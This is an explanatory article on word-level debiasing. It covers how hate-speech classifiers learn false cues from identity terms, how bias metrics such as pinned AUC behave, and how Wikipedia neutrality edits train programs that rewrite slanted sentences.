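# Finding and replacing biased words: what word-level debiasing can do, and what it misses in epistemic stance, framing and tone

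## Bias in a classifier and bias in a text

Lexical debiasing means trying to reduce bias in language by finding particular words and deleting, masking or replacing them. Engineers apply it to the data that trains text classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "hateful" and "neutral". Editors and developers of editing tools apply it to prose that people will read, such as encyclopedia articles and news reports. Both groups call this "debiasing", but the engineers are trying to make a classifier less biased, while the editors and tool developers are trying to make the text itself less biased.

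*Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma, 2019) reports that its own classifier scored "kat is a woman" at 0.63, which counts as hateful, and "alice is a woman" at 0.23, which counts as neutral. The name Kat and the sentence are both harmless, so the fault is in the classifier. This is classifier bias, which means basing the label on a word that should not decide it.

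A text can also be biased when no classifier is involved. *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) gives an example from Wikipedia's records. A sentence described small cottage-style houses making way for "these McMansions", and an editor changed the last word to "homes". Besides identifying what replaced the cottages, "McMansions" expresses contempt for large, pretentious houses. This is biased wording, meaning wording that conveys a viewpoint in a text that ought to be neutral.

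Debiasing a classifier and debiasing a text are judged by different standards. An engineer who replaces "kat" with a tag such as "PERSON" in the training data produces an ugly sentence, but no reader will see it. The replacement succeeds if the classifier's mistakes become fewer and more evenly spread. When an editor replaces "McMansions", people read the new sentence, so it has to be grammatical and report the same facts as before. A method could therefore work well for classifiers and badly for prose, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

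The survey *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) reports that papers on "bias" in language technology use different and sometimes inconsistent ideas of what bias is, even when their systems do the same task, and do not explain the differences. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019), Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues called their task "neutralizing" to avoid giving "debias" a second meaning, since other researchers already used that word for altering the numerical representations inside models. Neutralizing a biased sentence means rewriting it to remove its slant while keeping its meaning.

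### How a classifier picks up a false cue

A typical hate-speech classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labeled as hateful or not, rather than from written rules. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The finished classifier gives any new text a score between 0 and 1, and its user picks the threshold above which a text counts as hateful. Because the labels don't mark which words made a text hateful, any word that appears mostly in hateful texts helps the program match the labels and gains weight, even if the word has nothing to do with hate.

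Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced one such error to the training data. They used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and human raters labelled each comment as toxic or not. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If toxic comments made up about 9.6% of the training data, as they did in the test set drawn from the same source, then a little over half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58).

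The classifier mislabeled the sentence because "gay" was a good clue to the label in that collection of comments. The network could take context into account, but it had seen too few harmless uses of "gay" for training to force it to tell them from toxic ones. Other identity terms, such as "atheist", were about as common in toxic comments as in the rest.

Words other than group names can also be false cues. Badjatiya and colleagues found that one Twitter account name occurred in 17 of their training tweets, 13 of them hateful, and that their classifier then scored an innocuous tweet mentioning the account at 0.80. "My house is dirty" scored 0.86, because "dirty" was frequent in tweets with the hateful label. They define a bias-sensitive word as one towards which the classifier is "unreasonably biased". No formula can determine what counts as unreasonable. Whether reliance on a word is a bias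 depends on the classifier's task. In their example, "Pakistan is a country with beautiful mountains", a program that picks out place names should associate "Pakistan" with the label "location", but a hate speech classifier should not associate it with "hateful".

Dixon and colleagues say that every classifier is designed to express a bias, in that a toxicity classifier is meant to score toxic comments higher. They object to unintended bias, which they distinguish from unfairness because unfairness depends on how people use the scores. Suppose a classifier scores all comments containing "gay" too high. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, people who want to discuss gay topics are at a disadvantage. If moderators instead read the high-scoring comments first and publish each one as they approve it, those people get published sooner and everyone else waits. If the site publishes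 the whole batch at once, the bias may not harm any commenter.

Classifiers work on numbers, and those of that period usually represented each word by a word embedding. This is a list of numbers (100 of them in the experiments of Badjatiya and colleagues) computed from the words that appear near the word in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists, and the words with the lists most similar to a given word's are called its nearest neighbours. This similarity helps a classifier handle words that are rare in its training data, but it also lets a false cue spread from a word to its neighbours. Embeddings can also be used for lexical debiasing, because a program can look up the neighbours of a suspect word and replace it with one of them. But the lists reflect how words are used rather than the attitudes they express, so a slur and the polite name for the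 same group may well be neighbours.

Large language models have since taken over much of this work, but the problem remains. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four of them as hate speech classifiers on sentence templates in which only the name of the group varied, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. All four agreed closely with the benchmark's labels overall, but changing the group changed the verdict on between 0.9% and 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. Hy4 Preview, the model with the most reversals, classed "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech and the same sentence about women as personal dislike. It missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points. For DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points.

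"I am a gay man" was a false alarm. In the tests by Wang and Song, differences between groups in false alarms mostly disappeared once the wording was the same for every group, but differences in missed hate speech remained. The tests used template sentences, and all four models come from Chinese developers, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary posts or to other models. They do show that a classifier can be very accurate overall and still judge some sentences by the group they name.

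### Slanted wording and Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Research on biased wording needs example sentences that someone has judged to be slanted, and much of it uses the judgments of Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Their Neutral Point of View policy (NPOV) requires articles to represent, fairly and in proportion, all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a white paper written largely at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, divides the policy into tone and due weight. Tone means avoiding biased language, including opinions stated as facts and facts stated as opinions ("Scientists believe that the Earth is round"). Due weight means giving each viewpoint space according to its prominence in reliable sources. If those sources are mostly harsh about somebody,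 an impartial summary of them will be harsh too, since the policy doesn't require articles to be bland or to take a position halfway between two camps.

Wikipedia is useful because it keeps past versions of its articles and lets editors attach a short comment to each change explaining why they made it. Recasens and colleagues went through about 2.7 million revisions of 7,464 articles with a history of neutrality disputes. They kept the changes of five words or fewer whose comment mentioned POV or NPOV, which left 16,819 edits. Each edit pairs a phrase that an editor found slanted with the replacement that editor thought better. Pryzant and colleagues later used much the same method on 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 and obtained about 180,000 pairs of sentences. Commissioning that many judgements would be expensive, but these were free and came from people who were trying to apply a written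 policy.

The collection method, however, favours bias that lies in small, local wording. Pryzant and colleagues discarded revisions that changed more than one sentence or more than half of the words, to be surer that the remaining changes were about bias. For their experiments they used only the pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. They concede that these pairs, about 55,000 in all, are probably among the simplest instances. Such a collection leaves out edits that repair an article by adding a missing viewpoint or moving a criticism out of the opening paragraph. If a researcher concludes from it that bias is mostly a matter of small, local wording, that finding is partly a result of the filtering. According to Johnson and colleagues, most quantitative research on NPOV covers tone alone. More automatic tools exist for tone, and one can assess it from the words on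 the page without asking what is missing.

Recasens and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias in wording. Framing bias is the use of subjective or one-sided terms, such as "McMansion" for "home". Epistemological bias is wording that makes a claim seem more or less believable than the evidence warrants. For example, "Kuypers claimed", unlike "Kuypers stated", casts doubt on what Kuypers said. Tone here means the attitude towards the subject or the reader that a passage conveys as a whole, which is narrower than Johnson and colleagues' use of the term.

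The simplest tool for finding biased wording is a lexicon, a list of words that share some property, such as expressing doubt or praise. A program checks each word of a text against the list. Recasens and colleagues made one from their Wikipedia edits by collecting every word that editors had replaced on grounds of neutrality in at least two different articles. Its 654 entries include "abortion" and "same-sex". Editors have fought over these words, so a warning is reasonable, but removing the word "abortion" from an article about abortion law would not make the article neutral.

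Precision and recall measure how well such a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that should have been flagged, and recall is the share of items the detector should have flagged that it did flag. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5-mini label machine-written texts as hateful or not, and compared its labels with human ones on a sample of 900. About 79% of the texts it called hateful were hateful by the human labels (a precision of 0.785), and it caught about 92% of the hateful ones (a recall of 0.919). Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision, while a short list of flagrant words tends to have high precision and low recall. When Recasens and colleagues used Wikipedia's list of words for editors to watch as a detector, its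 recall was low because most of the words that editors had changed were not on it.

### Words, or what a passage does with them

A longer list of biased words would catch more, and if bias were a property of words, it could be removed by compiling a complete list and replacing each entry with a neutral equivalent. The opposing view is that bias depends on how words are used in a passage, so the same word can be slanted in one sentence and accurate in the next, and a passage can be slanted without containing any word that belongs on the list.

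Whether a word is biased can depend on its context. Johnson and colleagues observe that calling somebody a dictator may be biased in one context and fairly reflect reliable sources in another. Recasens and colleagues examined two edits, both made in the name of neutrality, that treated "point out" in opposite ways. One editor replaced "pointed out" with "said" before a contested claim about a conspiracy theory, while another replaced "clearly states" with "points out" before the claim that slavery was horrible and cruel. The edits differed because the second claim is generally accepted and the first is not, which is information a lexicon does not contain.

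Replacing words cannot remove every kind of slant. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) classifies framing bias and epistemological bias as linguistic bias, and places omission bias and informational bias outside that category. Informational bias is slant that comes from which facts a writer includes, leaves out or places together, whatever the wording. Linguistic bias also involves more than vocabulary. The definitions tested in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) include one about word choice and a separate one about using grammar to manipulate agency, that is, who appears to have done what.

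The two camps partly agree. The detector that Recasens and colleagues built looks at the neighbouring words as well as the word itself, and the other side accepts that "McMansion" is a loaded term. They disagree about how much of the bias a word-level method can address and how much damage it does, and evidence can bear on both. Lexical debiasing depends on whether people or programs can identify the biased word in a slanted sentence. For classifiers, the question is whether hiding words evens out the errors and how much it reduces accuracy. In prose, any replacement may change what the sentence claims as well as how it sounds. Language models can now rewrite a whole sentence where older programs swapped a word, which should help if bias depends on the passage. But they are difficult to score, and Johnson and colleagues urge caution about letting language models judge neutrality, partly because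 most commercial models have Wikipedia in their training data.

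## The case for replacing words that mislead a classifier

If a classifier scores "I am a gay man" as toxic because of the word "gay", the most direct remedy is to remove the word. A classifier that never receives "gay" or "Muslim" must score a comment on its other words, and the other words in "I am a gay man" are not hostile. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call this remedy "blindness".

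Badjatiya and colleagues argue that hatefulness depends on how words combine, so a strong signal from one word is suspect. In "That Indian guy is an idiot and he owns a Ferrari", the man's nationality and his car have no bearing on whether the sentence is abusive. They would therefore train the classifier on "That NATIONALITY guy is an idiot and he owns a CAR", which keeps the insult. They also suggest using a dictionary of abusive words to keep openly hateful vocabulary off the list of words to replace.

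Individual words can still mislead recent models, which is the problem that replacing them is meant to solve. *Self-Debias* (2026) reproduces a language model's reasoning about a comment that asked how many women sit on school boards and added that the writer's own board had "6 women and 4 men". The model first analyzed "the keywords", then identified "women" and "men" as sensitive terms, and concluded that the comment was toxic.

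### Adding neutral examples

Dixon and colleagues kept the words but changed how often they appeared in harmless text. They listed 51 identity terms by hand and compared each term's frequency in toxic comments with its frequency overall. "Homosexual" appeared in 0.8% of toxic comments and 0.2% of all comments, while "heterosexual" was slightly less common in toxic comments than elsewhere.

For each of the terms with the worst imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added non-toxic text containing the term until toxic examples were as common as in the whole dataset. They balanced short and long comments separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length. Few harmless comments contained these terms, so they used 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic. Raters checked 1,000 of the passages and judged 99.5% of them non-toxic.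 As a control, the team trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages instead.

To test the classifiers, they wrote sentence templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" (not toxic) and "___ people are gross and universally terrible" (toxic), and filled the gaps with 50 identity terms. This gave 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Every term went into the same sentences, so any difference in scores between terms is due to the terms themselves. Badjatiya and colleagues later used the same set under the name Wiki Madlibs.

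Interpreting the results requires two measures. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5. ROC-AUC can be computed without choosing a threshold, so it suits classifiers whose users each set their own.

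ROC-AUC can miss bias when it is computed separately for each group. Dixon and colleagues show this with a hypothetical classifier that gives inflated scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not. Among the "short" comments, the toxic ones still mostly score higher than the harmless ones, so the ROC-AUC is 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall" or "average". The bias appears only when harmless "short" comments are ranked against toxic comments about other people. Pinned AUC therefore computes ROC-AUC on an equal mix of comments containing the word and comments drawn from the whole collection. In the example, it is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words.

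The pinned AUC equality difference adds up the gaps between each word's pinned AUC and the overall figure:

difference = Σ |AUC − pinned AUC(w)|, summed over all words w on the list

A lower total means that the classifier performs more evenly across the words, but not necessarily well. Random scores would give 0.5 for every word and a difference of zero, so the measure is informative only alongside ROC-AUC.

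Adding the targeted passages lowered the difference from 6.37 to 4.07, while the random passages raised it to 6.84. The corresponding sum for false alarms fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages. With 50 terms and a gap of at most 1 for each, a single classifier's total could not exceed 50, so these totals presumably pool the ten training runs. The bias fell by roughly a third, so most of it remained, and ROC-AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

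### Finding the words automatically

Badjatiya and colleagues objected to this method because a hand-made list covers only the words that somebody thought of, and because new passages contain other words that may skew the data in new ways. They proposed finding the suspect words automatically and replacing them in the training data. For comparison, they took suspect words from Dixon's list as well as from two automatic methods.

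The first, "skewed occurrence across classes", counts words in the labelled training data. A word qualifies if it occurs more than a set number of times and appears in more hateful texts than neutral ones. As printed, the rule then ranks the qualifying words by the number of texts that contain them and uses the ratio of hateful to neutral texts only to break ties. A word found in 900 texts, 451 of them hateful, would therefore rank above a word found in 899 texts that were all hateful.

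The rule also compares raw counts without adjusting for the size of the two classes. A word spread evenly through a mostly hateful collection therefore passes easily, while hardly any common word should pass when few of the texts are hateful. Only about a tenth of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, yet "get" is first on their list, followed by "youre", "nerd" and "mom". It is hard to see how "get" could appear in more toxic comments than harmless ones, so the program may not have followed the printed rule exactly.

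The second method, "skewed predicted class probability distribution", questions the classifier directly. The program submits a text consisting of one word w and records the probability p(c|w) that the classifier assigns to each class c. The word's score is the highest of these, leaving out the neutral class:

SPCPD(w) = max p(c|w), over every class c except the neutral one

With only two classes, this is the probability of "hateful". A word counts as bias-sensitive if its score reaches a threshold, usually near 0.5. In their example, "muslims" scores 0.81, so it counts. The words this method identified in the Wikipedia data included "pissed", "righteous", "kitten", "snake", "wash" and "jew".

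The second method has the advantage of needing no access to the training data. Badjatiya and colleagues ran a vocabulary of 400,000 words through Perspective, Google's public service for scoring toxicity, and built test sentences from the words that scored highest. In August 2018 the service gave toxicity scores of 0.87 to "that arab killed the plants" and 0.78 to "People will die if they kill Obamacare". Scoring single words can therefore help find real errors on sentences, at least by suggesting which words to test.

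### Five kinds of replacement

Deleting a word would leave a gap in the sentence, so Badjatiya and colleagues looked for substitutes that keep some of its meaning or grammar. The crudest is a part-of-speech tag, which turns "Muhammad" into "NOUN". A named-entity tag keeps a little more meaning by replacing a name with its type, such as PERSON or ORGANIZATION, but it doesn't apply to words that don't name an entity.

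Nearest-neighbour replacement uses word embeddings to find alternatives to a suspect word. Each time the word occurs, the program picks at random from the word itself and its K nearest neighbours. Using several words in its place is meant to weaken a false association with any one of them.

WordNet, a database of English, links words to broader terms called hypernyms, such as "red" to "colour". The program moves up these links from the suspect word until it reaches a term that already occurs in the training data. The team also tried starting the search up to five levels higher. As the starting level rises, "Muslim" becomes "person", then "cause" and finally "entity". But WordNet's levels are uneven, and "Hindu" needs three steps of generalization where "Muslim" needs two. At the lowest level, the program replaced "queer" with an anti-gay slur.

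The fifth method, centroid embedding, replaces the word with a dummy tag. The tag's embedding is the average of the word's embedding and those of its neighbours with the same part of speech, so the tag represents a region of meaning rather than a single word.

### Results on sentences

The team trained the same type of classifier with each replacement, using Dixon's list of terms, and averaged ten runs because results varied a lot from run to run. The first two columns of figures are for the template sentences, and the last is for ordinary Wikipedia comments.

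| Treatment of the listed words | ROC-AUC, templates | Pinned AUC difference, templates | ROC-AUC, ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.948 | 2.785 | 0.957 |
| Dixon's added examples | 0.957 | 1.699 | 0.958 |
| Named-entity tags | 0.945 | 2.893 | 0.956 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 0.958 | 1.053 | 0.953 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.910 | 3.480 | 0.937 |
| WordNet, starting two levels up | 0.958 | 1.634 | 0.956 |
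| Centroid embedding | 0.971 | 0.629 | 0.955 |

Centroid embedding did best, cutting the pinned AUC difference from 2.785 to 0.629, or from about 0.056 to 0.013 per term. Dixon's method reached 1.699. Centroid embedding also raised ROC-AUC on the templates from 0.948 to 0.971. Part-of-speech tags came second. WordNet beat Dixon's method at only one of its six starting levels, and only narrowly. Nearest neighbours and entity tags made the classifier more uneven.

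This is good evidence for hiding words, and it comes from whole sentences. But the templates favour the method, because every identity term appears equally often in toxic and harmless ones. The term therefore carries no information about the label, and a classifier loses nothing by ignoring it. On ordinary comments, centroid embedding lowered the score very slightly, from 0.957 to 0.955.

The Wikipedia comments are also an easy case because their labels record whether a comment is rude or disrespectful, which one can usually judge without knowing which group it mentions. Hate speech, however, by the definition Badjatiya and colleagues give, attacks people on the basis of attributes such as race or religion. HateCheck, the benchmark Wang and Song used, labels "You are human garbage" as not hateful because it attacks no protected group. Replacing nouns with a part-of-speech tag would turn both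 "I hate Muslims" and "I hate Mondays" into "I hate NOUN", so no classifier could tell them apart.

### What a one-word score can show

Pinned AUC requires balanced test sentences for every word on the list. Someone had to write templates for Dixon's identity terms, and would have to write more for "nerd" and "basement". Badjatiya and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper measure, Pinned Bias, which needs only the classifier and the list. It takes the score p(w) of each word submitted alone and averages its distance from a reference value φ:

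PB = Σ |p(w) − φ| / |T|, summed over the words w in a list T of |T| words

The measure comes in three versions with different reference values. The symmetric version sets φ to 0.5. The asymmetric version sets it to 0.5 or the word's own score, whichever is lower, so that only scores above 0.5 count. The mean version uses the average score of the whole list. Suppose that a classifier scores three words at 0.81, 0.30 and 0.60, which average 0.57:

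| Score of the word alone | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Pinned Bias (average) | 0.203 | 0.137 | 0.18 |

The symmetric version is odd for this task because it treats 0.5 as ideal and penalizes a classifier for giving a harmless word a low hate score, as it should. Under the mean version, a classifier that scored every word 0.9 would count as unbiased. The asymmetric version makes the most sense, and Badjatiya and colleagues mainly rely on it because they consider wrongly leaning towards "hateful" the more serious fault.

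People usually write comments in sentences, so a score measured on single words is useful only if improving it goes with fewer errors on sentences. The team's own results include a case where it did not. For Dixon's list, nearest-neighbour replacement improved the asymmetric score, which is measured on single words, from 0.0144 to 0.0023. On the template sentences, the same replacement made the classifier worse, raising the pinned AUC difference from 2.785 to 3.480 and lowering ROC-AUC from 0.948 to 0.910. Anyone choosing by the single-word score alone would still have preferred it to Dixon's added examples, which scored 0.0058 but did improve results on sentences.

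The measure can also miss bias. The score before any treatment was very low, at 0.0144. Badjatiya and colleagues concluded from such figures that the classifier "is not biased" towards the terms on Dixon's list, but the untreated classifier had a pinned AUC difference of 2.785 on sentences containing those terms. A word can score below the 0.5 threshold alone and still push a harmless sentence above it when other words have already raised the sentence's score.

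The best one-word results have a further problem. With centroid embedding, the mean version for Dixon's list falls to 0.0000, so all the terms get the same score. The other two versions (0.0499 and 0.0000) imply that this score is about 0.45. The classifier probably receives the same input for all the terms, and the team notes that most of the words on the list are nouns. If so, the zero confirms that the replacement hid the words, but it doesn't measure how the classifier judges the sentences around them. Identical inputs would also even out the template results, which would explain part of the fall to 0.629. They would not explain the rise in ROC-AUC on the templates, because that required the classifier to get better at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones.

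Badjatiya and colleagues also tested centroid embedding on five sentences of their own. The hate score for "Are you a nerd?" fell from 0.928 to 0.294. "He is a gay" fell from 0.786 to 0.493, just under the threshold for hateful, while "katrina is a female african who is sikh" fell only from 0.782 to 0.535 and stayed above it. This is the right kind of evidence, but five invented sentences are too few to settle anything.

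A bias score computed only on the hidden words also misses any bias in their replacements. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, repeated the WordNet replacement on another set of tweets with a newer classifier. "Muslim", "woman" and "terrorist" all became "being". Pinned Bias fell from 0.027 to 0 for the original words but rose from 0.002 to 0.016 for the replacements, so by this measure more than half of the bias had moved to the new words. The original evaluation could not detect this because it tested only the words on the list.

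The opening argument also depends on the classifier never having been exposed to the word, which stopped being true when engineers began building classifiers from language models already trained on large amounts of general text. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) hid the identity words in Dixon's labelled comments before using the comments to train BERT, a language model from 2018. The average false alarm rate on the template sentences was 7.69% with the words hidden, compared with 7.31% when they were left in. They suspect that BERT's earlier training had linked the identity words to words that often accompany them, and that those words served as stand-ins.

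### The flaw in pinned AUC

Pinned AUC can make a classifier look less biased when only the test data has changed. Its inventors reported this weakness about a year after proposing the metric, in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They took an early version of Perspective and the balanced template sentences, and deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay". The classifier was unchanged, but its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91.

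The reason is that a pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons, since the harmless comment in each pair can come from the group or from the general sample, and so can the toxic one. The comparison that reveals false alarms pairs harmless comments about the group with toxic comments from the general sample. In a balanced set, it supplies a quarter of all pairs. After the deletion, two thirds of the "gay" sentences were toxic, and the share of these pairs fell to about 17%. Real comments containing "gay" are also disproportionately toxic, so on real data the measure would tend to understate the bias it was designed to find.

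This does not overturn the figures for centroid embedding, because the template set is balanced for every term, but it does limit them to artificial sentences. A companion paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), proposed keeping the comparisons separate. The first measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments about the group. The second measures how well it separates harmless comments about the group from toxic comments about anything else, and a low value indicates false alarms. The third measures how well it separates toxic comments about the group from harmless comments about anything else, and a low value indicates missed abuse. Because the comparisons are separate, unequal numbers of toxic and harmless comments do not distort them.

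Researchers took some time to settle on these measures. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) found little consensus on how to measure bias or its removal. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) described the second and third measures as the usual ones but argued that rankings alone are not enough. Pinned AUC remains in use. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used it to audit five commercial moderation services, while acknowledging its limitations, and found that the services still often relied on group names to predict hate speech.

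### What the Twitter word list measures

One can see why "jew" or "nerd" might mislead a classifier on Wikipedia comments. The words that the counting method picked out from Twitter are harder to explain: "lol", "yo", "my", "ya", "girl", "wanna", "gotta", "dont", "yall" and "yeah". Apart from "girl", none of these names a group of people, and it is hard to say what stereotype a classifier could associate with "my".

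For this list, the symmetric and asymmetric versions of Pinned Bias are both 0.4370 before treatment, which is possible only if every word scores at least 0.5. The average score is then about 0.94. The mean version is 0.0174, so the words' scores hardly differ. Ten separate prejudices would be unlikely to produce such similar scores. More likely, the classifier has learned something the words have in common, or it gives a high score to almost any short, casual tweet.

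The labels could explain both. Badjatiya and colleagues merged tweets labelled "hateful" with tweets labelled only "offensive", so a friendly tweet containing a swear word may count as hateful. People who swear on Twitter also tend to write "wanna" and "yall". If the merged class is much larger than the neutral one, a rule that compares raw counts will also select ordinary words such as "my". The list may then reflect informal writing and the make-up of the dataset more than any unjustified link between particular words and hate. Some of that informal writing is dialect, and Garg and colleagues report that classifiers are more likely to mislabel posts in non-white dialects as toxic.

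Hiding the listed words did not measurably harm the classifier's performance. With centroid embedding, the words' scores dropped to about 0.48, and ROC-AUC on the Twitter data went from 0.955 to 0.958. Those words were evidently unnecessary for classification, as supporters of the method would expect. But performance may have held steady because so many similar words remained. When the team searched the same tweets with the one-word method, the top ten were "feelin", "clap", "lovin", "gimme", "goodnight", "callin", "tryin", "screamin", "cryin" and "doin". The two lists share a casual style but no words. If the classifier associates that style with hate, the other casual words will still produce the same errors after ten are replaced.

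## The case for replacing loaded words in prose

Replacing words in prose has an advantage over hiding them from a classifier because a reader can see and judge each change. If a program underlines "pilfered" in "Most of the gameplay is pilfered from DDR" and offers "based on", a person with no training in machine learning can accept the suggestion, reject it or think of something better. Anybody can also read a list of loaded words and object to an entry. People can clearly work this way, because Wikipedia's volunteers have been doing it since at least 2004.

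### Wikipedia's words to watch

Wikipedia's style manual lists "words to watch", including "fortunately", "notable", "often" and "speculate". Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018), in *Mind Your POV*, quote the manual's statement that "There are no forbidden words or expressions on Wikipedia". The manual advises editors to be careful with certain expressions and to remove those that flatter, disparage, stay vague or endorse a viewpoint. Editors therefore use the list to find words to check, then decide for themselves whether to change them. This partly answers the objection that "dictator" may be slanted in one article and accurate in another, at least as long as a person makes the decision.

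Editors who think an article breaks the neutrality policy can tag it, which puts a banner at the top. Pavalanathan and colleagues tested whether tagged articles then lost their loaded words. They took roughly 1,700 articles with at least 40 revisions after the tag and calculated what share of each revision's words appeared on each of ten lists. One list was the words to watch. The others included hedges such as "seems", positive and negative words, and "strong subjectives" such as "overkill".

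The wording might have been changing before anybody added the tag, so they fitted an equation that separates the old trend from the new one:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the share of words on a list, T is time, and X is 0 before the tag and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the tag, β₂ is any sudden jump when the tag appears, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. A negative β₃ means the listed words became rarer than they would have been if the old trend had continued.

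β₃ was negative and statistically significant for nine of the ten lists. Over the 40 revisions after the tag, words to watch fell by 5.4%, positive words by 7.7% and strong subjectives by 8.7%. The exception was a short list of 27 factives, words such as "regret" that take the truth of what follows for granted.

There was no comparison group of untagged articles, so the tag may not have caused the whole drop. The drop was 5.4%, or about one in eighteen of the words to watch, so either the editors overlooked most of the problem or most uses of "often" and "notable" were harmless. The manual's own advice makes the second explanation more plausible. If it is right, a program that replaced every listed word would make mostly unnecessary changes.

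Pavalanathan and colleagues also followed 4,378 editors after somebody had corrected their wording for neutrality. The editors' use of words to watch fell by only 1.9%, which was not statistically significant. Their use of negative words fell by 13.5%, and their use of words on three other lists fell by smaller amounts. Many editors may not have noticed the corrections, because Wikipedia does not directly notify people of them. But a talk page discussion, which does trigger an email, made no further difference except to the use of negative words.

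Correcting a text thus seems to improve it without teaching its writer much, so somebody has to correct the next one too. On Wikipedia, that work falls mainly on experienced volunteers. Pryzant and colleagues found that people with less than a month on the site made 15% of the neutrality edits in their dataset, compared with 34% of edits in general. A program that suggested corrections could save experienced editors a good deal of time.

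### Learning from the editors' corrections

The Wiki Neutrality Corpus, which Pryzant and colleagues built to train such a program, pairs sentences from before and after a neutrality edit. They discarded large edits, changes of fewer than four characters, spelling or grammar corrections, edits that added references or links, changes to tables or punctuation, and edits in which most of the words were proper nouns. To match each old sentence with its new version, they compared nearby sentences and paired those with the most wording in common, dropping the pairs whose lengths differed most.

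This left 181,496 pairs. The dataset also uses 385,639 sentences as examples of neutral writing because each stood next to a corrected sentence and the editor left it unchanged. It is reasonable to assume these sentences are neutral, but some may not be, since an editor may fix one sentence and leave bias in a neighbouring one.

They labelled 500 pairs by hand to see what kinds of bias the edits corrected. Framing bias accounted for 57.7% and epistemological bias for 25.0%. What they call demographic bias, assumptions about gender, race or a similar category, accounted for 11.7%, as in "a lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity". The remaining 5.6% were noise.

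"Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text" describes the one-word pairs used in its experiments as about a quarter of the corpus, but its own counts give 31% (55,503 of 181,496 pairs). Either way, most corrections involved more than one word. Pairs in the whole corpus average 4.05 changed words, so those left out of the experiments must average about 5.4.

### Two programs that neutralize a sentence

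MODULAR, the first of the two programs, finds the loaded word and then rewrites the sentence, with a separate component for each job. The detector gives every word a probability of being biased:

pᵢ = σ(bᵢWᵇ + eᵢWᵉ + c)

Here bᵢ is a list of numbers from the language model BERT that represents word i in its context. The term eᵢ records information from older word lists, such as whether the word is a hedge or a factive. Training sets the weights Wᵇ and Wᵉ and the constant c, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The detector also receives the article's topic, because neutrality edits were more common in history and politics than in meteorology. Each word's training label was 1 if the editor had changed or deleted it and 0 otherwise.

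The second component, the editing module, is a neural network of a kind then common in machine translation. Its encoder turns each word of the sentence into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Its decoder uses these to write a new sentence one word at a time, and can copy words from the original. Before training the decoder on corrections, the program slightly shuffled the words in each neutral sentence, dropped a quarter of them at random, and trained the decoder to restore the original. The decoder learned the patterns of ordinary encyclopedia sentences this way.

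The detector then has to tell the editing module which words to change. MODULAR does this with a "join embedding", a single list of numbers v that it adds to each hidden state in proportion to the detector's suspicion:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + pᵢ · v

Suppose the detector gives "pilfered" a probability of 0.95 and "gameplay" 0.02. The hidden state for "pilfered" then receives nearly all of v, while that for "gameplay" hardly changes. In training, the decoder learns to treat a large amount of v as a sign that the word needs replacing and a small amount as a sign that it can be copied. Because the amount varies continuously, the decoder can still keep a word the detector flagged if the rest of the sentence supports it.

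The corrected sentence is nearly identical to the original, so a program can get most words right by copying the original. Pryzant and colleagues therefore weighted mistakes on the words the editor had introduced 1.3 times as heavily as mistakes on other words.

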